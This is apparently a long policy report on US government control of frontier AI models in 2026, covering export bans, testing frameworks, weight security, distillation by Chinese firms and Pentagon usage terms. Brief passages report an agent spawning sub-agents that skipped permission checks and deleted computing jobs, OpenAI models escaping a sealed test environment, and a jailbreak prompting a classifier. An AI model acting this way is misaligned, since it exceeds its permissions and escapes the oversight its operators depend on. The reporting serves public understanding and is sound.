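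No court has decided the question. Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, sued the US government on 23 June. It said that it had a contractual right to use Fable 5 and that the model was integral to its platform, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). Legion dropped the case once the models were available again, as its lawyers noted in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*.

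### The terms of the return

On 26 June, Lutnick wrote that there were now "appropriate safeguards" to let certain trusted partners use Mythos 5. He exempted a list of organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff from the licence requirement. Fable 5 remained unavailable. This suggests that officials cared more about who the users were than about the jailbreak, because Mythos 5 would do many things without a jailbreak that Fable 5 was built to refuse.

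Meanwhile, Anthropic worked closely with the government to train a new classifier. It blocks the technique from the Amazon report more than 99% of the time, but it also blocks more harmless requests during everyday programming. Lutnick lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable 5 went back on sale the next day. He wrote on X that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

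According to Lutnick's letter, as quoted by Spencer Fane, Anthropic had committed to detect and address security risks, to work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the right to bring back the licence "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments". He did not define either condition or offer the company a hearing before doing so.

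Anthropic's own list was longer. The company promised officials more early access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, with its engineers on hand during the tests. It also promised to report significant jailbreaks, join the Treasury's clearinghouse and set aside computing power for government research. Some of this continued earlier work, so outsiders can't tell how much Anthropic conceded to get its models back. But its cooperation since then is hard to call voluntary, because it made these promises while its best product was off the market, and Lutnick can ban the product again if the company breaks its commitments to him.

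### OpenAI's limited launch

The National Cyber Director's office and the White House's science policy office asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 but did not order it to. Altman discussed the model with Lutnick on 24 June. A source told Axios that Lutnick wanted to be sure every relevant part of the government had "tested and approved" it.

Two days later, OpenAI launched the model for a small group. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, it wrote that it was limiting the launch at the government's request and did not think such a process should become "the long-term default". According to Quartz (2026), there were 20 initial partners, and Altman told employees that the government was approving access "customer by customer". Roytburg and Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* that OpenAI executives described the process more mildly, saying the company sent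 officials a list of names and got feedback.

Some evidence suggests that OpenAI acted freely. It called its situation voluntary, and its talks with officials had begun before Anthropic lost its models. It also gave a safety reason for a phased release, writing that its tests could not capture every way people might use GPT-5.6. In those tests, the model found flaws and some of the building blocks of an exploit in the Chromium and Firefox browsers but never completed a full attack, so it did not cross the company's critical threshold for cyber risk.

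The evidence of pressure is stronger. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* quotes a post by Altman saying that the limited launch was "bad news" and that OpenAI had been planning open access, so the request changed the company's plans. OpenAI also called the limited launch "the strongest path to broader availability", which suggests it feared that refusing would delay the full release. Fable 5 was still switched off at the time, and officials had reportedly asked Anthropic to withdraw it voluntarily before they banned it.

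No public evidence shows that anyone threatened OpenAI, but a threat was unnecessary because an administration official had already told Axios that any model at Mythos's level or above would have to go through the administration (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026). The GPT-5.6 launch is therefore best described as pressured, although OpenAI might have accepted some limits anyway.

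CAISI did more testing before the wider release, and OpenAI's technical experts stayed in Washington during it to answer questions. On 7 July, a source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI the green light. A White House official rejected that description, saying "No such permission is required or granted." Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) reported the public launch two days later. The official may have been right about the law, but Lutnick had said a week earlier that the government had worked to "approve" Fable 5.

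### Is the August framework a licence?

Critics call the August framework a licence in all but name. The Center for American Progress, a think tank that is strongly critical of the administration, makes the case at length, but Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to President Trump, also describes an "informal" licensing regime. Their argument depends on three premises:

1. A lab that declines what officials ask risks a serious cost.
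2. The government can impose that cost at will.
3. Labs know this.

If all three are true, a lab will submit its models and wait for approval much as it would under a licensing law.

Section 3(c) of Executive Order 14409 provides that nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Just Security argues that Trump could not lawfully have created such a requirement by executive order anyway, unless he relied on an existing statute, and that courts would quickly have stopped him.

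But section 3(c) only limits how officials may read section 3. It does not take away their powers under other laws, and Lutnick relied on one of those laws to ban Fable 5 ten days after Trump signed the order. So that ban did not breach section 3(c), and another would not either.

The evidence that labs face consequences for declining comes from Fable 5 and from Kessler. At the July hearing, Representative Ami Bera asked how the government could make the next lab come forward voluntarily. Kessler answered that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the order's pathway. His answer was close to an open threat, and it tied the export controls directly to the voluntary testing.

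The June case is weaker evidence about testing than critics suggest. Anthropic had let the government test Fable 5 but reportedly refused to withdraw a model already on sale. No lab is known to have suffered consequences for declining to take part in the August framework. Meta was slow to join the government's reviews, and nobody has reported that officials punished it, though it may not have had a model that worried them.

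The government can impose controls like these at will for a few weeks. Kessler confirmed that other departments did not review the June letter and said they did not need to. Lutnick acted about a day after Jassy's warning, without sending Anthropic any written evidence. Legion sued eleven days later, and the controls ended before a judge could rule.

The power is less secure over a longer period. Its legal basis is doubtful, and Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) reports that a federal judge has already ruled against the Pentagon's separate measures. In addition, the export controls shut the models down completely only because Anthropic could not check its users' nationality. A lab that could check would have been able to keep serving Americans, though it would still have lost its foreign customers and locked out some of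 its own engineers.

The June order could amount to a licence even though it came after the release and a licence comes before. Lutnick's letter also covered Anthropic's foreign employees, and Commerce could restrict their access to a model that has not yet gone on sale. Commerce would have one of its stronger legal positions there, since these employees may handle the weights. A lab that fears a ban just after launch also has good reason to seek officials' approval beforehand, when changing its plans is easier.

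Labs know all this. Kessler made his remark at a public hearing, and one person familiar with the June events told Axios, "Companies will not screw with the White House."

The premises therefore hold well enough to show that labs with models around Mythos's level are under pressure, but they do not quite show that the August framework is a licence. A company that applies for a licence can usually find out what it must do, and the licence then gives it some protection. Early testing did not protect Anthropic. Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) complains that "nobody knows what the requirements are to get licensed", including the administration. Since officials deny that they give permission, a lab also has no formal refusal to appeal. In these respects a lab is worse off than it would be under an explicit licensing law.

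Pressure to cooperate can also come from outside the government. The law firm Ropes & Gray expects that if most labs join the framework, taking part may become a normal standard of care, and a lab that stays out could damage its reputation. Many voluntary standards create this kind of pressure, which is much less worrying than a threat from the Commerce Department.

The Center for American Progress also warns that a president could secretly favour a friendly company, or give one political party's committee early access to a model and deny it to the other. There is no evidence that either has happened, but both would be hard to detect under unpublished rules. That is a good reason to publish the rules, even if one trusts the current officials.

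### The letters from Congress

Members of both parties objected to the June order. In a letter of 18 June posted by the U.S. House of Representatives (2026), Representatives Sam Liccardo, Jay Obernolte, Scott Franklin and Ted Lieu asked Lutnick to answer twelve questions by 26 June. Their questions included whether Commerce had followed the notice procedure that the 2018 act requires, whether other models had the same abilities, and whether anyone had asked Anthropic to pause before ordering it to. Kessler's testimony in July covered some of this, such as the lack of a review by other departments, but he did not produce the technical evaluation behind the order.

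Five senators wrote a broader letter on 3 August, the day the White House announced that it had finished the August framework. Kirsten Gillibrand, Adam Schiff, Mark Warner, Christopher Coons and Mark Kelly addressed it to Lutnick, Bessent and four other senior officials, including Secretary of State Marco Rubio. The letter, which the U.S. Senate (2026) has posted, makes nine requests. The main ones were for:

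- the public standards for deciding that a model is dangerous enough to restrict;
- the legal authority for each kind of restriction, including limits on foreign nationals inside the United States;
- a way for a company to see the evidence, answer it and appeal;
- the criteria for narrowing or lifting a restriction, so that an isolated jailbreak is not treated like an unacceptable capability.

The senators also asked about model changes that officials had requested, formally or informally, while a company faced possible export controls. They wanted to know what law allowed such requests and how officials recorded them. Anthropic's new classifier is an obvious example of such a change. It changed the product for every customer, and the public knows about it mainly because Anthropic chose to describe it.

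The senators also argued that unpredictable bans help China, because customers who cannot count on American models will buy Chinese ones. They noted that one Chinese lab's share price roughly doubled after the June suspension, but this is weak evidence because share prices move for many reasons. They also cited a company breached by OpenAI's models that investigated with a Chinese model because American models refused to help. The labs' safeguards caused that refusal, not a government ban, although a lab that fears a ban may well make its safeguards stricter. The senators' general point is still reasonable, because a hospital or bank that lost Fable 5 overnight in June would want a replacement that the US government cannot suspend.

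The senators asked for an answer within 30 days, and no reply appears to be public. Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* on 13 October that the framework was still unpublished, so the public standards the senators had requested ten weeks earlier were still missing.

Kessler has given the fullest public defence of the administration's approach. He told the House committee that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security". He described the restrictions on Anthropic as a step toward objective standards for the whole government. When asked whether the administration would publish rules for the industry, he said "I think that's going to happen" (Swift, 2026, *Export limits on Anthropic LLMs a step toward industry standards*).

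A sensible argument for this is that a regulation can take months to write, and a lab may release two new models in that time. The June order took about a day to issue and lasted less than three weeks. If Amazon's researchers had found a universal jailbreak, even Anthropic's defenders would probably have wanted officials to act that quickly.

But the government can act quickly without keeping its reasons secret. Congress could let Commerce suspend a model immediately, provided it sends the company written reasons within a few days and the suspension expires unless a court or a senior official renews it. As a smaller step, Mayer Brown suggests that Commerce might use its existing rules to publish the technical features that make a model a concern. Anthropic also wants a law, and wrote on the day of the order that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a process that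 is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

The Center for American Progress would likewise give the president a temporary power to restrict models, with mandatory disclosure and court review. It describes two recent bills, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, as early attempts to address some of these problems.

### The European alternative

The European Union openly requires AI companies to cooperate, which American officials deny doing. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their providers, The Next Web reported that month. The maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

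These powers come from the EU's 2024 AI Act. The Act presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk" if the developer used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train it. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting that condition, and may argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can then demand documents or access to the model. If it finds a serious risk, it can require the developer to fix the model, restrict it or withdraw it from the market. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must share its preliminary findings and let the developer respond. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel or reduce the fine.

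None of this is voluntary, but a lab can plan for it. A lab can tell from its own training records whether the law presumes that its model poses a systemic risk, whereas the American threshold is classified. It also knows which body will decide and where to appeal. In June, by contrast, Anthropic had to deal with the Treasury, the White House and the Commerce Department within about a day, and the reasons officials gave afterwards were not fully consistent.

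The European system also has weaknesses. The amount of computing used to train a model is a crude measure of its danger, and "systemic risk" is broad enough to leave the Commission a lot of discretion. The Commission's powers are only a few months old, so labs cannot yet know how strictly it will use them. A procedure with hearings may also be too slow for an emergency, where the American approach has an advantage.

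A lab may still prefer the American approach. US officials cannot fine it for staying out of the August framework, and a company with good connections can often settle a problem in a few meetings. But officials can also reverse an informal decision without any formal process. In September, the White House asked labs to withhold new models from British testers, then dropped the request less than three weeks later. The European rules demand more, but they are more predictable for a lab that needs to know months ahead whether it can sell a model.

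## How source code and model weights are protected from theft

Rules about who gets to use a model first are much less useful if someone else can copy the model. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Fox Business on 21 July 2026 that foreign developers had sent American models "hundreds of millions of hits" to "try to reconstruct their code and the thought process of the models", MeriTalk reported. Five days earlier, the Chinese company Moonshot AI had released Kimi K3, a strong open-weight model.

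Bessent was talking about distillation, in which a developer trains one model on another model's answers. Distillation does not reconstruct a lab's code, since the answers do not contain the programs that the lab used to train its model, and the developer still has to write its own. Bessent was closer to the truth about the "thought process", because some developers have tried to obtain the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers.

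### Four things a lab can lose

People often use "source code security" to cover four different losses:

| What someone takes | What the taker gains | What the taker still lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The finished model, to run, retrain and strip of its refusals | The lab's methods for building the next model |
| Training and serving code | Those methods, and ways to run models cheaply | The weights, and the data and chips to train new ones |
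| Product code | The design of an application built around the model | The model itself |
| The model's answers, for distillation | Examples that pass on some of its skills | The weights, the code and any skill the examples miss |

Stolen model weights are the most urgent loss for national security, because the thief gets all of the model's abilities at once and the lab cannot undo the theft. Training code may be worth more in the long run to a competitor with plenty of chips, who could use the methods in it to build several generations of models.

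The research organisation RAND calls such methods algorithmic insights and treats protecting them as a separate problem, with 44 possible lines of attack. An engineer who changes jobs can take a good idea along from memory, which would be impossible with a trillion weights.

### Keeping the weights inside

Because model weights are so large, a lab can slow their theft by limiting outgoing traffic. Suppose the weights take up one terabyte, or 8 × 10¹² bits, enough for 500 billion numbers at two bytes each. Over a connection of 1 gigabit per second, a thief could copy them in 8 × 10¹² ÷ 10⁹ = 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours, and finish overnight before staff arrived. If the lab limits outgoing traffic to 1 megabyte per second, the same theft takes 10¹² ÷ 10⁶ = 1,000,000 seconds, or about 11.6 days.

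Anthropic uses such limits to "leverage model weight size to create a security advantage", as it explained in a passage that AI for Less Suffering quotes. But a limit only delays a thief, and the lab still has to notice the theft in time. A thief who compressed the weights to a quarter of their size could copy them out in only 2.9 days. The limit also does little to protect source code, since a thief could copy out a 60-megabyte file in a minute.

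A lab can block outgoing connections unless someone has approved them. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes setting the company's computing clusters to do this by default. Some connections must stay open so that the model's answers can reach customers.

The thief might instead take over the account of someone with permission to copy the weights. Labs can make this harder by giving fewer people access and requiring a second person to approve each use. Anthropic has also reduced the number of automated accounts with permanent access. A hacker who takes over a program that uses such an account usually gets the account's permissions.

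Encryption protects weights on a disk, but an ordinary computer has to decrypt them into memory to run the model. Some newer chips can keep the weights encrypted in memory and decrypt them only inside the processor. A separate server releases the key once the chip has proved, with a cryptographic signature, that it is running approved software. An administrator at a cloud company who copied the computer's memory would get only encrypted data. The weights would still be at risk if the chip or the approved software had a flaw.

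None of this stops an employee who needs the secrets for work and decides to sell them. Labs can check a candidate's references and criminal record, but they usually cannot find out whether a foreign intelligence service has approached the candidate. So they also log what employees do and look for unusual copying.

Theft by an insider can continue for months. Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential AI material to a personal cloud account between May 2022 and April 2023, according to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). Ding was also secretly dealing with two Chinese companies. He was arrested in March 2024, 22 months after the uploads began.

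AI agents now need to be monitored too. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a summary of the company's document on the security blog rud.is, describes an incident in which an Anthropic employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents that skipped the usual permission checks, and one of them deleted a large number of computing jobs. Anthropic learned of the agents only because of the deletion. It thinks the agent made a mistake, but has no record that could confirm this. An agent that was trying to steal something might have left the jobs alone and gone unnoticed.

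### How strong the protection is

The usual yardstick dates from 2024, when Nevo, Karpur and colleagues published *Securing AI Model Weights* at RAND. They defined five security levels by the strongest attackers a lab could probably stop:

1. amateurs;
2. professional hackers looking for easy targets;
3. cybercrime syndicates and insiders;
4. the leading state hacking agencies in their ordinary operations;
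5. the most capable states when the lab is a top priority.

Labs generally do not publish which of these levels they have reached. The speaker in *Security*, an undated talk on the website of the research group FAR.AI, estimated that most frontier labs were finishing level 2 and moving into level 3, with a few perhaps starting on level 4. This was one person's judgement, and labs may have improved since.

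Since May 2025, Anthropic has applied ASL-3, a standard from its own scale, to its most capable models. According to rud.is, the company aims to stop criminal groups, hacktivists and corporate spies. It does not claim to stop sophisticated insiders, or states that combine several unknown software flaws. This is roughly equivalent to RAND's level 3, except that it excludes the most difficult insiders.

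Anthropic also thinks that no frontier developer could stop such a state. That would include OpenAI and Google, although Anthropic cannot inspect its competitors' defences.

Anthropic narrowed its promise to protect against theft by insiders in May 2025. It had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", but the new wording excluded all sophisticated insiders. The standard would probably still cover an engineer who copied files to a personal account, as Ding did, but it might not cover an administrator who knew how to avoid the logs. This is a large exclusion for a company whose models run in several other companies' data centres.

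Outsiders cannot fully check the rest of the standard. Anthropic lists ten controls on its weights, including limits on outgoing data, approval by two people and hourly logins for powerful cloud accounts. It blacked out the caveats on six of them in the public version of its report, without identifying which six. Publishing the weak points would help thieves, but without them readers can't tell how well the controls work.

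In April 2026, contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic used a flaw in a data-collection platform to obtain an access key. For about two weeks they could have used the key to reach Mythos Preview, the model Anthropic had restricted because of its hacking ability. Anthropic shut off the access within 90 minutes of learning about it. The contractors did not get any weights, but if they had, shutting off access would have come much too late.

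By that month, Anthropic had already concluded that its exposure was growing faster than its defences and that well-resourced attackers might want Mythos. It moved about 150 product engineers to work on security, reliability and privacy, and paused most new product features. Anthropic also has to guard against its own models breaking out of its systems. That summer, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a sealed test environment through an unknown flaw. A human attacker could use the same kind of flaw, though the escape is not evidence that anyone could have taken OpenAI's weights.

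### The leak of Claude Code

The best-known loss of source code in 2026 was accidental. On 31 March, Anthropic published version 2.1.88 of Claude Code, its tool for programmers, with an internal file that VentureBeat (2026) identified as a 59.8-megabyte source map. Programmers usually release this kind of software in a compact form that is hard for people to read. A source map connects that form to the original code so that developers can find mistakes.

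An intern at another company noticed the file and posted a link to it. Within hours, people had copied about 512,000 lines of code across GitHub, and Anthropic could no longer get it back.

The leak exposed the "harness", the software that tells the model how to use other programs and sets some of the limits on its behaviour. *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool’s source code* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the leak did not include Claude's weights, so competitors could study the harness's design but would still need a model to use with it.

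Anthropic said the leak was a packaging mistake caused by human error and exposed no sensitive customer data or credentials. Roy Paz, a researcher at the security company LayerX, was more concerned that the code revealed details of Anthropic's internal systems, which sophisticated attackers might use to get around safeguards. An early version of Claude Code had exposed its source code in a similar way in February 2025, so Anthropic had reason to check for this mistake.

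Limits on outgoing data could not have helped, because Anthropic was deliberately publishing the package. An automatic check for source maps before each release probably would have helped.

### Copying a model through its answers

Labs often use a large model's answers to train a smaller one that costs less to run, a method called distillation. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, President Trump's technology adviser, called this use legitimate and vital to open innovation, but objected to large, covert campaigns aimed at American companies' technology. The training step can be the same in both cases, so the dispute is about whether the developer had permission and how it got the answers.

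Anthropic's largest accusation is against operators linked to Alibaba, the Chinese technology company. In a letter reported on 24 June, it said they had collected 28.8 million exchanges with Claude through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts between 22 April and 5 June (Freifeld, 2026, *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*).

That is about 1,150 exchanges per account over 45 days, or 26 a day. A programmer using Claude to find a bug could easily send more than that in an afternoon. PYMNTS's *US Threatens Sanctions on China Over Alleged AI Model Theft* explains that a single distillation request looks the same as a legitimate one. A lab therefore has to look for patterns across accounts, such as hundreds of them sending similar requests about the same narrow skill.

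In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) raised the figure for Alibaba and gave counts for four other Chinese companies. The daily averages here follow from its totals:

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
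| Zhipu (Z.AI) | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 | 20,000 |

It also accused SenseTime of buying recorded conversations with Claude, and MiniMax of secretly running a reselling service to collect them.

Alibaba's campaign peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or up to about 857 per account. A person wouldn't type that many questions in a day, though a company's software might send them. Some of these accounts should therefore have been easier to spot than the average of 26 suggests. When Anthropic banned one group of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another group.

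The totals measure how much the companies used Claude, which is not quite the same as how much they copied. Anthropic says Moonshot sent almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude over ten days, presented the answers as Kimi's, and saved at least some of them for training. One customer's requests contained internal code and working credentials from several large Chinese companies, so if Anthropic's account is right, Moonshot exposed those companies' code to an American lab.

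A small fraction of the exchanges might have been enough to improve a competitor's model. In its August risk report, Anthropic treated roughly 10,000 transcripts as the minimum for a successful distillation attack, provided that training on them also improved dangerous skills. If each transcript took 100 exchanges, the 28.8 million exchanges in the June letter would make 288,000 transcripts, almost 29 times the minimum.

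#### What the accused and others say

*Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), an article about the letter in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quotes Tian Feng, a former dean of SenseTime's research institute. Tian called the accusation an attempt to hold back China and said that distillation is common across the industry. He is right that distillation is common, but that does not answer the charge about fraudulent accounts. Anthropic's September accusations also included SenseTime. Alibaba had not answered a request for comment when the article was written.

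China's commerce ministry denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models and argued that distillation was widespread in both countries, according to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*. Asharq Al-Awsat's *China Criticizes US 'Smearing, Sanction Threats' Against Chinese AI Firms* (2026) reported that the ministry also said many American companies had distilled Chinese models. The comparison is weak if the American companies used open-weight models under licences that allow distillation, because nobody needs a false identity to study such models.

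Independent evidence is limited. Bessent said officials had found "watermarks" of American models in many Chinese ones, but MeriTalk's report includes no example. Strictly, a watermark is a hidden pattern that a developer deliberately puts into a model's output. Bessent may have meant something looser, such as a Chinese model calling itself Claude, but a model could also have learned to do that from conversations posted online. The next day, OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman said it was too early to tell whether recent Chinese models had copied his company's.

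Better evidence came in November, when a person familiar with Z.AI's work told reporters that increasingly effective safeguards against distillation had helped delay the company's next large model, GLM-5.5, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). This suggests that Z.AI relied on other models' answers. But the source was anonymous, and safeguards were only part of the reason for the delay.

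Someone very likely collected Claude's answers on a huge scale, because Anthropic can count the requests on its own service. Outsiders have less reason to be sure who was behind the accounts, since Anthropic has not published the evidence it used to identify them. It is even less certain how much the Chinese models gained. Anthropic also has a commercial interest here, because sanctions would hurt cheaper competitors.

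#### Making answers less useful to copy

Anthropic bans related accounts together, asks suspicious users to prove their identity and blocks requests that look like extraction attempts. It also makes Claude summarise its reasoning, because another model learns less from a summary than from the full text. When the company tested its defences by training models on the protected transcripts, those models' gains in programming and hacking clearly fell, but the results in biology were mixed. Anthropic called the defences "not yet highly robust" against deliberate attempts to bypass them.

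One lab's defences can also push attackers towards another lab's models. According to Anthropic, Zhipu tried to copy the hacking skills of Fable 5, gave up because of the safeguards, and switched to an older Claude model and another American lab's best model. Labs therefore have good reason to share warnings, and the government could help pass them on.

Restricting access to a model protects it from distillation better than any of these measures. Anthropic had seen no distillation attempts against Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which the public cannot use. But it warned in its August report that stealing the weights becomes more attractive as labs close the other routes.

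### What the government can add

Labs probably cannot protect themselves against the strongest states on their own. Learn Anthropic, which reproduces Anthropic's account of its safety policy, cites a RAND finding that robust protection against states is "currently not possible" and will need help from the national security community. Version 3 of the policy nevertheless recommends RAND's security level 4 for the industry, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Anthropic does not claim to have reached that level itself.

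The most useful help the government could give would be secret intelligence. The National Security Agency might know that foreign hackers are targeting a lab or using a particular flaw, and a warning could let the lab block the attack before it starts. The government can also investigate people more thoroughly than an employer can. A lab could require government vetting for the few employees who handle weights, although it would lose some good foreign researchers or have to keep them away from the most sensitive work.

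Prosecutors can punish thieves they can arrest. A federal jury convicted Ding in January 2026 of several counts of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. The judge later dismissed the espionage charges and imposed a 12-month prison sentence, the Associated Press reported in *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex* (2026). The Justice Department is appealing the dismissal. The case took almost two years from arrest to verdict, and prosecuting a defendant who stayed in China would be much harder.

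Sanctions can reach foreign companies that a court cannot. The Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, signed in January 2023, covers foreigners involved in significant thefts of American trade secrets. For each company that the government identifies in a report to Congress, the president must impose at least five penalties from a list that includes freezing the company's property, according to the text on GovInfo. The State Department first used the law in February 2026, against a Russian national and two companies that had dealt in secrets stolen from an American firm, according to King & Spalding's *U.S. Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets* (2026).

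On 19 October, three months after Bessent's threat, the State Department used the same law against five Chinese companies connected to Ding, including Ding's start-up and MiraclePlus, an investment firm that had funded it. The Treasury's sanctions office added the five to its lists, and Americans may no longer invest in them or buy significant amounts of their shares or debt. China's commerce ministry called the sanctions "egregious" and said China's progress in AI had nothing to do with stolen secrets.

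In late November, the Commerce Department put Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary Apex and six other companies on the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that cannot receive controlled American goods without a licence (*U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist*, 2026). The department will normally refuse these licences. It cited a significant risk that the companies would divert advanced chips, but did not claim that they had already done so (Bot Mutiny, *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List*, 2026). Alibaba says Apex "never diverted" restricted chips and plans to contest the listing (Stanciuc, *US blacklists Alibaba’s Singapore unit Apex over its Megaspeed ties*, 2026).

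The October sanctions concerned an employee's theft and the November listings hardware. None of these measures punished a company for distillation. Investigators had been looking into the chip sales since 2024, so the Apex listing was probably not a reply to Anthropic's complaint, despite the timing.

Punishing distillation directly would be harder. Osmonbekov (2026) reported in Fortune that current export controls do not cover it. The 2023 law applies only to the theft of trade secrets, and an answer that a lab sells to anyone with an account is hard to call secret. The government would have a stronger case if someone extracted reasoning that the lab had tried to hide, or opened accounts with stolen credit cards. In April, the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously backed a bill that would identify foreigners who extract "key technical features" of closed American models and allow sanctions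 against those foreigners, according to PBS.

Limits on chips may slow a distiller more than sanctions would, because the distiller still needs computing power to train on the answers it has collected. A Commerce rule that took effect on 19 November requires licences before Chinese companies can use large numbers of advanced American chips in data centres abroad. A person familiar with Z.AI's plans said the rule could delay GLM-5.5 into 2027. Moonshot expects the time between its major models to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing. Sanctions also come too late to stop people using a model such as Kimi K3, whose weights are already public.

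### Whether a government copy adds to the danger

Officials may need a model's weights for the most thorough tests, but each new copy could be stolen. Testing through the lab's own service creates no new copy, and the lab can disable a stolen login.

The risk of theft depends partly on the length of the loan. If a government site had a 5% chance each year of losing the weights to a thief, holding them for 30 days would add a risk of about 0.4%. At a much weaker site, with a yearly chance of 25%, the same 30 days would add about 2.3%. Nobody knows the real chances, but either added risk is small enough that a good test could justify it, provided officials delete the weights afterwards.

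The risk looks greater if many labs take part. If six labs each submitted two models a year for 30 days each, the government would hold weights for 360 model-days a year. The site would rarely be empty, and one break-in could expose several competitors' models at once. A foreign intelligence service would therefore have more reason to attack it than to attack any single lab.

The government's own security record is worrying. Dark Reading reported that in January 2025 the Treasury sanctioned a Chinese hacker after attacks on targets that included the department itself. In November 2026, an intruder got into systems at the Treasury's financial-crimes bureau. The NSA is better at security, but it has also lost hacking tools. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published them in 2017, and attackers used one to spread the WannaCry ransomware around the world.

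The added danger of a government agency holding model weights depends mostly on which agency it is and what kind of system it uses, so these cases do not show that every government computer is unsafe. An isolated machine in a classified facility is much harder to reach than an office network, and may well be safer than a lab's cluster, which has to serve customers. Agencies that protect military secrets also have more practice defending against foreign states than a young company does.

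The confidentiality and insider-threat terms of Executive Order 14409 and the secure storage reportedly planned under the August framework should reduce these risks. But a lab cannot enforce the order's terms in court, and enforcement would not recover stolen weights.

Officials should therefore do most of their testing through the lab's service and ask for weights only when a test needs them. The lab's engineers could watch officials erase the weights after such a test. The government has not said publicly whether the August framework requires deletion.

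## Who decides how the government may use a model

Testing, using and controlling a model require separate permission, and a lab can allow one without the others. Officials test a model to find out what it can do. An agency with permission to use a model can put it to work, for example to search the agency's own systems for flaws. Whoever controls the model decides how it behaves, including which requests it refuses. CAISI often tests models with their safeguards off, but that doesn't give the Treasury the right to use the same version against a hacker. A model may also refuse some requests from an agency that has paid for it.

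### How a lab keeps control after the sale

A usage policy is a lab's list of rules for what customers may do with its models. A contract with one customer can relax those rules or add to them. Neither physically stops a customer from breaking the rules, and the lab can close the account or sue only after it finds out about the breach. Technical safeguards act on each request as it comes in, whatever the contract allows.

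Labs can loosen these controls a good deal for a government. American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude since 2024, and since March 2025 the Defense Department has had dedicated versions called Claude Gov. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), written by Judge Rita Lin, describes the differences:

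| Control | Ordinary Claude | Claude Gov at the Defense Department |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Shapes how the model behaves | Shapes how each new version behaves |
| Monitoring | Detects harmful activity and can sometimes intervene | Records risk scores that Anthropic cannot see, and cannot intervene |
| Usage policy | Anthropic's commercial rules | Fewer rules: allows offensive cyber operations, but not mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare |

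Once Claude Gov is running on the department's systems, Anthropic cannot read the prompts, alter the model or switch it off. Anthropic therefore mostly had to trust the department to follow the two remaining bans. If an officer had used Claude to track thousands of Americans, Anthropic might have learned of it only from news reports.

Civilian agencies have sometimes faced tighter controls than the military. In 2025 Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) because the CDC was using the ordinary commercial version, which was meant for the general public. Anthropic had no objection to the agency's work and helped it get a suitable setup.

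### The uses Anthropic refused

For a long time the Pentagon seemed content with Anthropic's terms. It gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed a two-year agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. That autumn, while the two sides were discussing a new military platform, the department told Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses".

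Anthropic dropped most of the restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Dario Amodei told the department that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably and that a mistake could kill people. On surveillance, he argued that AI had changed what was possible "in ways that existing law was not written to address".

On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put "any lawful use" language into every AI services contract. He met Amodei on 24 February and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but gave the company until 5 pm on 27 February to accept the language. If it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. Judge Lin later noted that these threats are hard to reconcile, because one treats Anthropic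 as a danger to national security and the other treats it as essential to national security.

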